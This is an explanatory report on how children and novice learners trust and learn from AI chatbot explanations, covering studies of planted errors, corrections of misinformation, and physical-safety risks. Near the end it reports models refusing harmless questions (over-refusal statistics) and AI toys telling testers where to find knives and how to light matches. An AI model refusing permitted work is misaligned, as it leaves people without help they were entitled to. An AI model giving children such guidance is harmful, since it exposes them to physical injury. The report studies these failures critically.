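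An explanation can expose an error only if people read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked adults to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. The participants made a first prediction, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

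The hidden instruction was easy to miss because it appeared in the easiest case, when the AI agreed with what participants had already chosen. Participants generally took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI's suggestion matched their own. The study did not involve language models or science, but if learners behave similarly, they will give a chatbot's error the least attention when it repeats a misconception they already have.

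### The standing of the device

Children may also believe an answer because of its source. The voice-assistant experiments by Haber and colleagues isolate this effect fairly well, because the experimenter read every explanation aloud herself and used the same wording whether she attributed it to the assistant, another child or a teacher. The assistant therefore had no advantage in voice or wording. On the first topic, before children had heard any other explanations, more of them sided with the assistant than with its rival. Whether the assistant's explanation was circular or gave a real reason made no detectable difference on that topic, either when the rival was another child (p = 0.68) or when it was a teacher (p = 0.10). With a teacher as the rival, a preference for real reasons emerged only across all five topics.

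When asked why they had chosen an explanation, children most often said they didn't know. Fewer than one in ten mainly said that the explanation was correct. One child preferred a source because "she's more smarter than five billion teachers".

Haber and colleagues suggest that children interpret a circular explanation differently depending on its source. When a person says that it rains because water falls from the sky, a child may conclude that the person doesn't know why it rains. She may not conclude this about a machine if she sees it as a tool that delivers information rather than as someone with beliefs. The experiments did not test this idea directly, and the way the experimenter introduced the sources may have given the devices an advantage. She told the children that either source could help find the answers, but she had first described the devices separately, as speakers that can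 answer questions.

The study did not test false explanations, but its better explanation of rain was that clouds "fill with water and get too heavy". This is close to the mistaken idea that a cloud is a bag that bursts, and a five-year-old could not be expected to object to it.

Other experiments suggest that children quickly stop trusting a machine that makes mistakes. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 American children aged 4 to 7 play a word game with a partner on video, either a small humanoid robot called Nao or a young woman. In each of eight rounds, the child saw an unfamiliar object and three invented names for it, such as "blap", "lorp" and "tunk". The partner suggested a name, then the child chose one. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

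In the first round, about 62% of the children chose the robot's suggestion and 61% the woman's, compared with 33% expected by chance. Trust rose while the partner, whether robot or woman, was right. After one mistake, between 57% and 68% of the children, depending on the group, still followed the partner. After two mistakes, 7% to 43% did so, and by the last round no group followed the partner more often than chance. Overall, the children did not trust the robot more than the woman. Older children were more sceptical than both younger children and the 168 adults who played the same game, but they trusted the robot for longer if it apologised.

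These children did not have to find the mistakes themselves, because after each choice a bell or a buzzer sounded, an arrow pointed to the right name, and the experimenter said who had been correct. In earlier experiments that Flanagan and colleagues describe, children aged 3 to 5 learned new words from a robot that had named familiar objects correctly, but not from one that had named them wrongly. Those children could notice the mistakes without feedback because they already knew what the objects were called.

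This explains much of the apparent conflict with the voice-assistant experiments. Young children trust a machine less when they find out that it is wrong, but a child who asks a chatbot how fish breathe rarely finds out if the answer is wrong. She can easily check its answers about her favourite football team or the weather outside, and these are mostly right. Each correct answer may increase her trust in its science answers, just as the robot's first four answers increased trust in its fifth, which was wrong.

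Teenagers and adults also rely on a chatbot's reputation. In interviews with Qiu and colleagues, Chinese middle-school students generally reported fairly high trust in chatbots. They tended to overestimate how well they understood AI, and social media influenced their views. Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), in *When the source is a bot*, watched 30 adults investigate everyday questions about science, health and food with a search engine and with a chatbot. With the chatbot, people often checked whether it had summarised its sources accurately, but not whether other sources agreed. This check would not catch an accurate summary of an unreliable webpage. *Who says that's true?*, the researchers' plain-language account, reports that many people accepted an answer because they recognised a website's name or felt that the chatbot was probably reliable. Almost nobody asked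 the chatbot for evidence or challenged its answer, although they could have done so in the same conversation.

### The illusion of understanding

A learner who feels she has understood something has little reason to keep checking it. Psychologists call this feeling an illusion of understanding when it goes beyond what she knows. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out, step by step, how each one worked. After trying, people lowered their ratings. They had recognised the parts and the general idea, and mistook this for knowing how the device worked.

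A wrong explanation can make learners feel that they understand, and may do so more easily than a right one. In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) investigated why some online videos get good ratings although they teach misconceptions as physics. They made two videos about force, one based on misconceptions and one scientifically correct, and tested them on 149 learners, most of whom knew little physics. They found that the misconceptions could leave viewers with an illusion of understanding. Better presentation cannot account for this, because the videos were equally long and equally easy to follow.

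A likely reason people believe misconceptions about force is that these fit everyday experience, such as seeing a toy car stop when nobody pushes it. Viewers have to imagine something they have never seen to understand the correct explanation, that the car would keep moving if friction did not slow it.

Correct explanations can also create an illusion of understanding. In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) point out that explainer videos in general can lead learners to overestimate their grasp of a topic, so they tried adding tasks after a physics video. Learners can follow every sentence of a video or a chatbot's explanation without producing anything themselves.

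The best recent test with a language model comes from mathematics. For *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), Asher, Cao and Carvalho recruited 400 American adults who could not set up a simple equation about fencing. The participants practised on three problems. In one, 500 feet of fence had to enclose a rectangle with sides x and y, except for a 10-foot gate, which gives 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. Another also read a general explanation, and a third got the general explanation plus a few sentences from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash about their own mistake. For the fourth group, the same model acted as a tutor and asked questions until they corrected the equation or ran out of turns. Everyone then rated the session and took a test:

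| Feedback after each attempt | "The feedback was helpful" (1–6) | "I feel well prepared" (1–6) | Test score on practised skills | Practice time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation only | 4.18 | 3.80 | 41% | 6.8 minutes |
| General explanation | 4.43 | 3.85 | 48% | 6.8 minutes |
| General and personal explanation | 4.77 | 4.14 | 42% | 7.3 minutes |
| Questions from a tutor | 5.03 | 4.67 | 54% | 13.3 minutes |

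People who received a personal explanation of their mistake found the feedback clearly more helpful than people who saw only the correct equation, and they felt better prepared. The two groups' test scores were almost the same, but the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points either way, so the explanations may have helped a little. Together, the three groups that received some form of explanation rated their feedback 0.45 standard deviations higher than the equation-only group did, but they did not score reliably higher on the test.

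People who felt better prepared did tend to score higher (a correlation of 0.31), and the group with the tutor had both the highest ratings of preparedness and the highest score. That group scored 9 percentage points higher than the two groups that only read explanations, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048) and did not extend to problems that went beyond the practised skills. The tutor group also took nearly twice as long. The participants were adults learning algebra, and a child might judge an explanation of photosynthesis differently.

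The tutor's questions gave people a chance to find out that they had not understood, which an explanation alone could not do. One participant removed a whole side of the rectangle to make room for the gate. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side, and the participant then wrote the correct equation. Someone who only read an explanation could agree with "subtract the gate" and still believe that it meant removing the side. The tutor guided people to a correct equation after 131 of their 206 errors. Asher and colleagues found that people who corrected more of their errors also scored higher, though these people may simply have been stronger learners.

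## What a wrong explanation does to learning

A learner can believe a wrong explanation without coming to lasting harm. She may forget it by the next day, or her teacher may put it right in the next lesson. The argument that chatbots' errors damage learning needs four premises:

1. Models give beginners wrong explanations.
2. Beginners seldom notice.
3. Beginners who accept a wrong explanation learn less as a result.
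4. Nothing later corrects the error.

The lasting harm from wrong explanations depends on how often the model is wrong, multiplied by how often its errors go uncorrected. A model that was wrong half the time would do little lasting harm if a teacher corrected every error the next morning, and one that is wrong once in a thousand answers does little harm on average even if nobody corrects it.

Even the best models sometimes get school science wrong, and small, cheap models often do. Learners who can work out the answer themselves catch most errors, but beginners asking about a new topic usually can't check an answer this way.

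### Planted errors in a statistics course

The most direct evidence for the third premise comes from adults learning statistics. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and placed it in an online course similar to those on Coursera. They programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics learners were studying. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot for help whenever they liked. They also had an online textbook and could search the web. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

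Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a Stevens News announcement from Li's university. Those who met errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors. Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence that they could do the work. Learners who follow a wrong explanation and then fail the exercise may well blame themselves.

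Practice scores fell furthest among people who knew little about the subject beforehand and among women. Non-native speakers of English and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. But among the engineering students, frequent users tended to do worse, so experience may not protect anyone. Some participants checked a reply only when it seemed to conflict with what they already knew, which doesn't help someone who knows nothing about the topic or misunderstands it. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Li suggests that teachers might withhold chatbots until students have learned the basics.

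The gap of roughly 35 percentage points probably overstates the effect of a typical error. The researchers designed the errors to affect topics that learners were practising, while many real errors concern details that no exercise depends on. The study was also a quasi-experiment, which means that the groups were not purely random. Learners chose when to ask the chatbot, so those who were struggling may have asked more and seen more errors. Li and colleagues used statistical methods to separate the effect of the errors from such differences, but these methods depend on assumptions about what else differed.

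Practice scores are an imperfect measure of learning. Participants could consult the chatbot while they worked, so someone who copied a wrong formula into an exercise would lose the mark whether or not they remembered the formula the next day. The scores show that people relied on the chatbot's errors, but not whether they still believed them a week later.

### When wrong feedback did no harm

A randomised trial from the same year seems to contradict these results. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues assigned 252 learners to four groups and had them work on twelve maths problems on a tutoring platform. The first group got feedback from a language model that was always correct, the second got feedback that contained errors half the time, the third got feedback that always contained errors, and the fourth got no feedback. Each lesson began and ended with the same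 two test questions.

Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly between the tests, as did learners whose feedback was always right. Both groups improved significantly more than learners who got no feedback. Learners who got half-wrong feedback did not improve significantly.

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the all-wrong group noticed the errors and thought harder. These learners spent more time on the problems and were more confused than those without feedback, and learners in general rated feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors. But prior knowledge made no significant difference to learning gains, which counts against this explanation. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback, so they should have gained more from it.

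The published summary of the trial reports which differences were significant but not how large they were. With about 63 people in each group, a difference between two groups has to reach roughly 0.35 standard deviations to be significant, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The odd result for half-wrong feedback is therefore hard to interpret. Feedback may be most confusing when learners can't tell whether to trust it, or the group may have improved by slightly too little to reach significance. The summary is also inconsistent about how useful learners found the feedback. One sentence ranks the all-wrong feedback as most useful, but a later one reports that usefulness declined as errors increased.

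Both studies can be right, partly because they made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared a chatbot that made errors with one that made none, while the maths trial found significant differences only between feedback and no feedback. A wrong explanation could therefore be worse for learning than a correct one but better than none.

In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had participants practise high-school-level maths problems with different kinds of help and then take a test without help. Participants learned most from a model's correct explanations, less from its incorrect ones, and least from seeing only the correct answer.

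The kind of error matters as well. The wrong explanations in that experiment contained arithmetic mistakes and wrong final answers, which can leave a sound method intact. In an earlier experiment with 1,200 people, Kumar and colleagues found that participants did better because they adopted the strategies in the explanations. One strategy was to pick an easy value for an unknown number. Suppose a price rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, and the explanation uses a starting price of 100. The price rises to 120, falls by 24 and ends at 96. If the model writes 94 instead, the learner has still seen how to solve the problem and will probably get the next one right.

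A student can still learn the right method from a calculation with an arithmetic slip, but a wrong explanation in science often contains no separate method to learn. If a child reads that summer comes when the Earth is closer to the Sun, she will use that false statement to answer the next question about seasons. Planted errors about statistical topics are probably more like this case than arithmetic slips are.

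Errors are also easier to notice in some settings than in others. If every piece of feedback is wrong, a learner soon has reason to doubt it, and in maths she can often check it. If the feedback gives x = 4 as the solution of 2x + 3 = 13, she can put 4 into the equation and see that the result is 11. Tutoring platforms also usually mark answers with ordinary software, separately from written feedback. If the platform in the trial did this, learners could find out that an answer was wrong even when the feedback said it was right. When a chatbot is nearly always right, its earlier answers give a child no reason to doubt a wrong one about the seasons.

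When a tutor marks a wrong answer right, the student has little reason to look at it again, as they would if a right answer had been marked wrong. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), an evaluation of model feedback in statistics education, cites a 2023 study by Li and others that found this kind of error particularly harmful because students had more trouble detecting it. It may also be common, since the tutor in the Scratch lessons that Jacobs and colleagues observed often overlooked students' errors.

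The third premise is therefore strongest for false ideas that a learner can't test and mistakes that a tutor doesn't correct, and weakest for slips in an otherwise sound method. False ideas that learners can't test are common in school science, but these experiments covered statistics and maths, and the ones that report participants' ages or backgrounds mostly used adults.

### Whether later corrections work

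*The Pretesting Effect*, a study of how people learn from wrong guesses, notes that learners are unlikely to correct their errors without feedback. A school student gets some feedback. Her class will come back to the seasons, a test may include a question on them, and a teacher may ask her to explain her answer. An adult who learns alone from a chatbot has fewer chances to be corrected.

When a correction comes, it usually works in part, though researchers have recently argued about this. A 2023 meta-analysis of dozens of studies by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk false scientific claims were on average unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues replied in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that this result came from pooling two different effects.

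Suppose a child rates her belief that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer on a scale from 0 to 100. She starts at 30, rises to 70 after a chatbot gives her this false explanation, and falls to 50 after her teacher corrects it. The correction lowered her belief by 20 points but left it 20 points above where it started. The meta-analysis counted the first kind of result as positive and the second as negative, and averaged them. This child's average would be zero, even though the correction removed half of the error's effect.

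In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend their measure by arguing that "debunking" means showing a claim to be false, not just making people believe it a little less. They agree that corrections have an effect, which, taken alone, was d = 0.39, where d is the difference between two sets of ratings in standard deviations. At this size, the average corrected person believes the claim less strongly than about 65% of uncorrected people do.

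Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, analysed the same data and found that people who had received a correction still believed the false claims more than people who had never seen them, by an average of 0.39 standard deviations. He warns against quoting either average because the studies behind them differ so much. Both may also be too high, because Chan and Albarracin found signs that researchers who study corrections tend not to publish failed corrections, while those who study persistence tend not to publish cases where little belief remained.

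People often keep relying on a wrong explanation after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In the standard experiment, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire, one of which suggests that someone had stored flammable liquids carelessly. A later report corrects this. When researchers then ask what could have caused explosions during the fire, many people still cite the liquids. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* notes that corrections reduce people's reliance on the false cause, but often not to the level of people who never read about it. People may still rely on the false cause even when they can recall the correction, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect*.

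One explanation is that a correction adds to memory without deleting anything. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* describes a theory in which people store the false information first, and anything related to it can bring it back to mind automatically. The correct information must come to mind at the same time, become linked to the false idea and compete with it. A denial alone competes weakly because it offers no other explanation. If a teacher says that distance does not cause the seasons and adds that the tilt of the Earth's axis does, the child has another cause to think of when she next hears the word "summer".

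A warehouse fire in an invented story matters little to the people who read about it, so these experiments may not be a good guide to beliefs that people have held for years. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, tested real beliefs. They recruited 375 adults who believed at least one myth about psychology, such as that people use only 10% of their brains, and picked out the myth each person believed most strongly. One group discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, which responded to their own reasons in three rounds of conversation. A second group read a textbook-style passage about the myth, and a third chatted with the model about something unrelated. Average belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed as follows among people who completed every stage:

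| | Before | Straight after | After 10 days | After 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed the myth with the model | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Read a textbook-style passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Chatted about something else | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

Belief in the myth fell 14 points in the third group over two months without any correction. Part of that drop is expected when researchers select each person's most extreme rating, because extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the next time. After statistical adjustment, belief at two months was about 20 points lower than in the third group among people who had discussed the myth with the model, and about 12 points lower among people who had read the passage. The difference between the model and the passage was no longer statistically reliable. Both corrections lasted, but the average person in each group still thought the myth more likely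 true than false, and people went on believing other myths about as much as before.

A child who was given a false explanation yesterday has had less time to grow attached to it than these adults, so it may be easier to correct. That is less likely if the explanation repeated a misconception she already had. In either case, someone has to notice the error to correct it, and they may not if the answer is right and only the reasoning is wrong.

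### Learning from mistakes on purpose

Teachers sometimes show students wrong solutions deliberately, and this can help. *Wrong answers, right learning*, from the University of Maine at Presque Isle (UMPI), summarises a 2025 review by Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer of 40 studies in mathematics, medicine and science. The review found that flawed examples can teach students both what to do and what to avoid. The benefit depends on how much students already know, how complex the task is, and what help they get. UMPI advises teachers to ask questions such as "Why is this step wrong?" and to avoid overwhelming novices.

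Even students who know that an example is flawed may learn little from it without help. *Learning from errors?* describes Chinese medical students who studied statistics from flawed examples. Those trained to explain the errors scored higher than the others, both immediately and on a later test. The untrained students' scores dropped from the first test to the second. Learning and the Brain, which explains research to teachers, reports on a meta-analysis of worked examples, mostly in middle- and high-school maths. It found that students learned more from correct examples alone than from a mix of correct and incorrect ones.

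Unlike a deliberately flawed example used in teaching, a chatbot's plausible error comes without a label marking it as wrong, a question about the mistake or a teacher. Once someone has found the error, a class could learn from it. For example, if a chatbot claimed that ice takes up the same space as water, students could try to explain why a bottle of water cracks in the freezer. But a beginner at home who doesn't know that an explanation is wrong has no reason to look for the mistake.

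### Teachers and textbooks also make mistakes

Children who don't use chatbots also get wrong explanations. Teachers and textbooks long gave the faulty account of how wings work, and some popular physics videos teach misconceptions about force. Classmates tend to share the misconceptions of the child who asks them. If a chatbot makes fewer errors than these sources, a child who switches to it may end up with fewer false beliefs, even though all four premises are true of her.

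It is hard to say how often this happens, because few of these sources have error rates that can be compared with those of models. No More Marking, a British assessment company, puts the error rates of textbooks and older tutoring programs at zero or nearly zero. That is plausible for the programs, whose developers could check every hint, but less so for textbooks. In 2001, the physicist John Hubisz reported on a two-year review of 12 popular American middle-school science textbooks. The reviewers had compiled 500 pages of errors, including a map on which the equator ran through the southern United States. Publishers may have improved since then, and a list of errors from whole textbooks can't be converted into a rate per explanation.

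Teachers hold false beliefs too. Corbett and Tangen cite research in which more than 90% of teachers believed that students learn better when teaching matches their "learning style", such as visual or auditory, although studies have found no such benefit. But this belief is about teaching, and a teacher who holds it may still explain photosynthesis well.

In 2013, Philip Sadler and colleagues gave 181 American middle-school science teachers the same test questions as their students. On questions without a popular wrong answer, students learned more from teachers who knew the right answer. On questions where many students shared a misconception, students learned much more from teachers who could also predict the wrong answer their students would choose than from teachers who knew only the right answer. A chatbot may therefore answer more science questions correctly than a teacher and still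 be worse at finding out what a particular child has misunderstood.

Which source a chatbot replaces matters more than the average accuracy across sources. A student with a knowledgeable teacher and a carefully edited textbook could do worse by switching to a chatbot that is right 97% of the time. But many children have no one to ask when they get stuck. *Scaling, Demonstrating and Personalizing* (Worden and Heffernan, 2026) describes randomised trials that compare AI-written explanations in middle-school maths with "business as usual", which in these trials means no support at all.

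For a child with no tutor, the relevant comparison is therefore often between a chatbot that is sometimes wrong and no explanation. Suppose she would score N on a topic without help, R after a right explanation and W after a wrong one. If a share e of the explanations is wrong, her average score with the chatbot is (1 − e)R + eW. This is higher than N as long as

e < (R − N) / (R − W).

The top of the fraction is how much more she learns from a right explanation than from no help, and the bottom is how much less she learns from a wrong explanation than from a right one.

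In the statistics course, the harm from wrong explanations was about 35 percentage points, which is probably high for a typical error. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* gives a rough figure for the gain from maths hints. Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari tested 274 people and found a learning gain of 17% with ChatGPT's hints and 1.85% without help, a difference of about 15 points. They had first checked ChatGPT's work for errors, so this difference applies to screened hints. According to The Hechinger Report, ChatGPT's work was wrong about a third of the time.

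With these figures, the chatbot would be better than nothing on average unless more than 15/35, or 43%, of its explanations were wrong. If a right explanation were worth only 3 points, the limit would be about 9%. The two studies used different tests and different learners, so neither limit is precise. But if 1% of explanations are wrong, they lower the average score by only about a third of a point, so even a slightly useful chatbot would still help on average. A child who gets one of the wrong explanations, however, could lose the whole 35 points on that topic and then build later lessons on the error.

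The calculation also assumes that right explanations help, but they may not if they replace the learner's own work. In an experiment with Turkish high-school students, those who practised maths with an ordinary version of GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than students who never had it, but 17% worse in the exam, which they took without the chatbot. In the formula, that makes R lower than N, so even a chatbot that was never wrong would leave these students worse off.

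The main explanation for the drop in exam results is that students used the chatbot as a crutch, but KQED, an American public broadcaster, notes that the chatbot's errors may have contributed. The chatbot answered only half of the problems correctly, and its method was wrong 42% of the time. Students who used a second version largely avoided the drop. That version had the correct solutions, but it also had safeguards to stop it from doing the students' work, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from removing the errors. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, explanations helped most when people had tried the problem themselves first.

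## Answers that could lead a beginner into physical danger

Answers that a child may act on carry more risk than a wrong explanation of the seasons, which may lose her marks but won't injure her. They can be dangerous for her even when they are true.

### Accuracy and safety

The table sorts four answers by whether they are true and whether they are safe for a ten-year-old who is alone at home:

| | Safe for her | Unsafe for her |
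|---|---|---|
| **True** | "A bath bomb fizzes because an acid and a carbonate react in the water and release carbon dioxide." | "You can see dark spots on the Sun through a telescope." |
| **False** | "Clouds are made of water vapour." | "Two cleaning products work better if you mix them." |

Astronomers do watch sunspots through telescopes, but they put a filter over the front that blocks nearly all the light. A child who points an unfiltered telescope at the Sun can permanently damage her eye. The statement about sunspots is true whether a child or an astronomer reads it, so a marker who checks only facts would accept it for both. The claim about cleaning products is both false and dangerous, because some of them give off poisonous gas when mixed. The claim about clouds is also false, but nobody could get hurt by believing it.

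Whether an answer is safe also depends on who is asking and what they might do next. More accurate models will make fewer false claims like the one about cleaning products, but they may still tell children about sunspots without mentioning the solar filter needed to look at them safely.

### What an expert takes for granted

Much writing about experiments is for people who already work safely. A chemistry teacher who reads "heat the mixture" thinks of goggles, an extractor fan, and a small test tube pointed away from everyone. The instructions may mention none of these, because they are standard in school laboratories. A child at the kitchen table has no goggles or fan and no teacher to stop her, and she can't tell from the instructions that anything is missing. A model trained on such writing can leave out the same precautions.

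Beginners also lack a sense of scale. A reaction that gently warms a test tube may boil over in a bucket, which a child would see as just a bigger version of the same experiment. Such a reaction gives off heat throughout the mixture, but the mixture can lose that heat only through its surface. A container twice as wide and twice as tall holds 2³ = 8 times as much mixture but has only 2² = 4 times the surface, so each part of the surface has to shed twice as much heat.

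A child who has lit a bulb with a 1.5-volt battery knows that current flows when the circuit is complete. The same is true of a wall socket, but a British one supplies 230 volts, about 150 times as much, which can kill her.

The safe answer also depends on whether the child asks why something happens or whether she can do it herself. If she asks why magnesium burns so brightly, a chatbot can tell her that the metal combines with oxygen and gets hot enough to glow white. If she asks whether she can try it at home, the answer should begin with "no" and then explain that the light can harm her eyes and that water makes the fire worse. It could also suggest that she ask her science teacher to demonstrate it or watch a video. Explaining only the chemistry would be a poor answer to the second question, even if the explanation were accurate.

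Children move quickly from harmless questions, such as "Why does my model volcano fizz?", to requests for instructions, such as "What else could I put in it?" A tutor can add to the risk by asking a child what would happen if she mixed two chemicals, because the obvious way to find out is to mix them.

### Incidents

In the best-known case involving a child, in December 2021, a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge, and it suggested touching a coin to a live plug. According to Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet*, Alexa was reading text it had found on the web, apparently about a challenge that had spread on TikTok in 2020. The girl was unharmed. Her mother stepped in, though she thought her daughter was too smart to try it, and Amazon soon changed the assistant, according to The Express Tribune's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl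 to touch live plug with a coin* (2021).

Alexa did not run on a large language model at the time, so the case doesn't show how often today's chatbots would make this mistake. The text it read out described a real fad accurately enough, but was dangerous as an answer to a child who wanted something to do. Chatbots that search the web can find the same pages, although a current model is much more likely to recognise the hazard.

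In 2025, doctors at the University of Washington described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide for three months, which poisoned him and put him in hospital for three weeks. The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide. The reply contained a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the man may have received a true answer that was unsafe to apply to food.

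Few such cases are public, but this doesn't show that they are rare. Lists of AI incidents depend largely on news reports, and a child who burns her hand may not tell anyone where she got the idea.

### Tests of AI toys

Consumer groups have tested AI toys for dangerous answers by having adults talk to them as a child might. PIRG, an American consumer group, tested several for its annual toy-safety report in November 2025. A teddy bear called Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, told testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and explained how to light a match. A small robot called Miko 3 also told them where to look for matches. Another toy, Curio's Grok, deflected most such questions. OpenAI then cut off access for the bear's maker, FoloToy, which briefly stopped selling the toy. In December, NBC News reported that another toy, Miiloo, had told the network's testers how to light a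 match and sharpen a knife. Common Sense Media has also warned against AI toy companions.

No child took part in these conversations, so nobody got hurt. The tests covered only a few toys, and the testers chose questions that were likely to cause trouble, so the results can't show how often a child would hear such an answer. They show that a company can put a widely used model into a product for small children without making its answers suitable for them. Most of these answers were probably true. Matches, for example, are often in a kitchen drawer, and an adult who asks where to find them needs no warning.

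### Tests of laboratory safety

Researchers at the University of Notre Dame and IBM tested whether models know the rules of laboratory work. On 765 multiple-choice questions, the best model, GPT-4o, was right about 87% of the time. When the researchers described experiments and asked the models to list the hazards, none of the 19 models scored above 70%.

A beginner's safety depends mostly on whether the model mentions hazards unprompted, because she won't ask about a hazard she has never heard of. Suppose an activity has three hazards and a model has a 70% chance of mentioning each one, independently. It will mention all three only about 34% of the time (0.7³). The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

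*LABSHIELD* (2026), a newer test, measures how well models that plan and carry out physical laboratory work, such as those that control robots, recognise hazards and choose safe actions. The paper points out that laboratory hazards are often hard to see, as with transparent glassware, and that the damage is usually irreversible. A photo from a child's kitchen could be just as hard for a model to interpret.

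Both tests are about professional laboratories, where "work under the fume hood" can be the right advice. A child experimenting in a kitchen has no fume hood and needs to be told not to do the experiment. A model could therefore do very well on these tests and still give her unsafe advice. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often models give children dangerous instructions for school or home experiments.

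### Whether the model knows it is talking to a child

The nearest substitute is a broader test of how models answer children. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, 50 on each of ten topics, including physical health and safety. They put the questions to 13 models in three ways, with no sign that a child was asking, with hints such as a mention of a school friend, and with the child's age range stated in the model's instructions. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as safe content, suitable language and sensible limits.

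When nothing suggested that a child was asking, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. Hints that the user was a child raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and stating the age raised them by 1.67, which brought every model above 3.8. The low scores without these cues are partly unfair, since an adult-level answer is reasonable in that case. But children often don't mention their age, and they would get the same answers.

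When questions contained hints, the models were more careful and most kinds of failure became less common, but the share of answers with a factual error rose from 3.4% to 7.6%. Factual errors were concentrated in questions about physical health. The models may have made mistakes as they simplified their answers, though the researchers didn't test this. With hints, the share of answers that encouraged something risky or overreacted to it fell only from 13.5% to 10.2%.

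The three commercial models in the test, GPT-5-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, were all smaller and cheaper than their makers' best. The researchers did not check the judge's scores directly against those of human experts. But a separate project, KORA, found a similar effect with 32 models. In *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, Herlin reports that scores for physical and legal safety rose by 27 percentage points when the model was given the child's age. The models could evidently answer more safely than they did by default.

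Newer models were not always safer in KORA's tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored lower overall than the earlier GPT-5.2, although both were near the top for physical and legal safety. The models that most often suggested involving a parent, teacher or other trusted adult tended to have the best overall scores (R² = 0.77, meaning that the frequency of this suggestion accounted for 77% of the variation in scores between models). Some of this link may exist because graders of child safety often look for that suggestion. It is still good advice for experiments, since an adult can provide some of the supervision and sense of scale that the child lacks.

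### Refusing harmless questions

A model could avoid dangerous answers by refusing every question about fire, poison or electricity, but it would be of little use for school science. Over-refusal means declining a harmless question because it resembles a dangerous one. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues tested for this with 250 harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright, while GPT-4 refused far fewer.

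In the test by Arif and colleagues, 25.1% of answers to questions with no sign of a child were refusals without adequate guidance. For questions about self-harm, the figure was 83.8%. If that figure also covers only questions with no sign of a child, the rate for the other nine topics together was about 19%. Some of these questions did call for a limit, so not all of the refusals were excessive. But a child who is told only "I can't help with that" doesn't learn what the danger is. In simulated longer conversations, the weaker models got worse mainly because they refused more and became less supportive, not because they gave more harmful content.

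Developers apply extra filters to chemistry and biology to stop people from making weapons. Besides training the main model to refuse, a developer can use a separate program, often a smaller model, to monitor the conversation. This program estimates the probability that a request concerns, for example, a chemical weapon, and blocks the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Pupils' questions about how insecticides work, why fireworks explode or how a virus enters a cell can come close to the threshold.

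Anthropic reported in 2025 that one filter of this kind increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points across ordinary use, and in 2026 that a newer version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. These averages cover conversations on all subjects, so the rate for chemistry and biology could be much higher. If those two subjects made up 2% of conversations (an invented figure) and all the refusals fell within them, the newer filter would block 2.5% of those conversations (0.05 ÷ 2) and the older one 19%. Nobody seems to have published the rate for school questions.

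Refusing to answer can also be more dangerous than answering. A child who asks what happens if two cleaning products mix may already be holding them, or may have just smelled something odd. She needs to be told immediately not to mix them, or to get into fresh air and fetch an adult. Since 2025, OpenAI has trained its models to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. In this case, that means explaining the danger without giving a recipe.

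OpenAI also publishes ready-made safety rules for developers who build products for teenagers, including rules on "dangerous activities and challenges". It warns that unclear rules can leave gaps in protection or cause "overly broad filtering". A rule against instructions for burning magnesium at home would still let a pupil learn why it glows, unlike a rule against all talk of burning metals.

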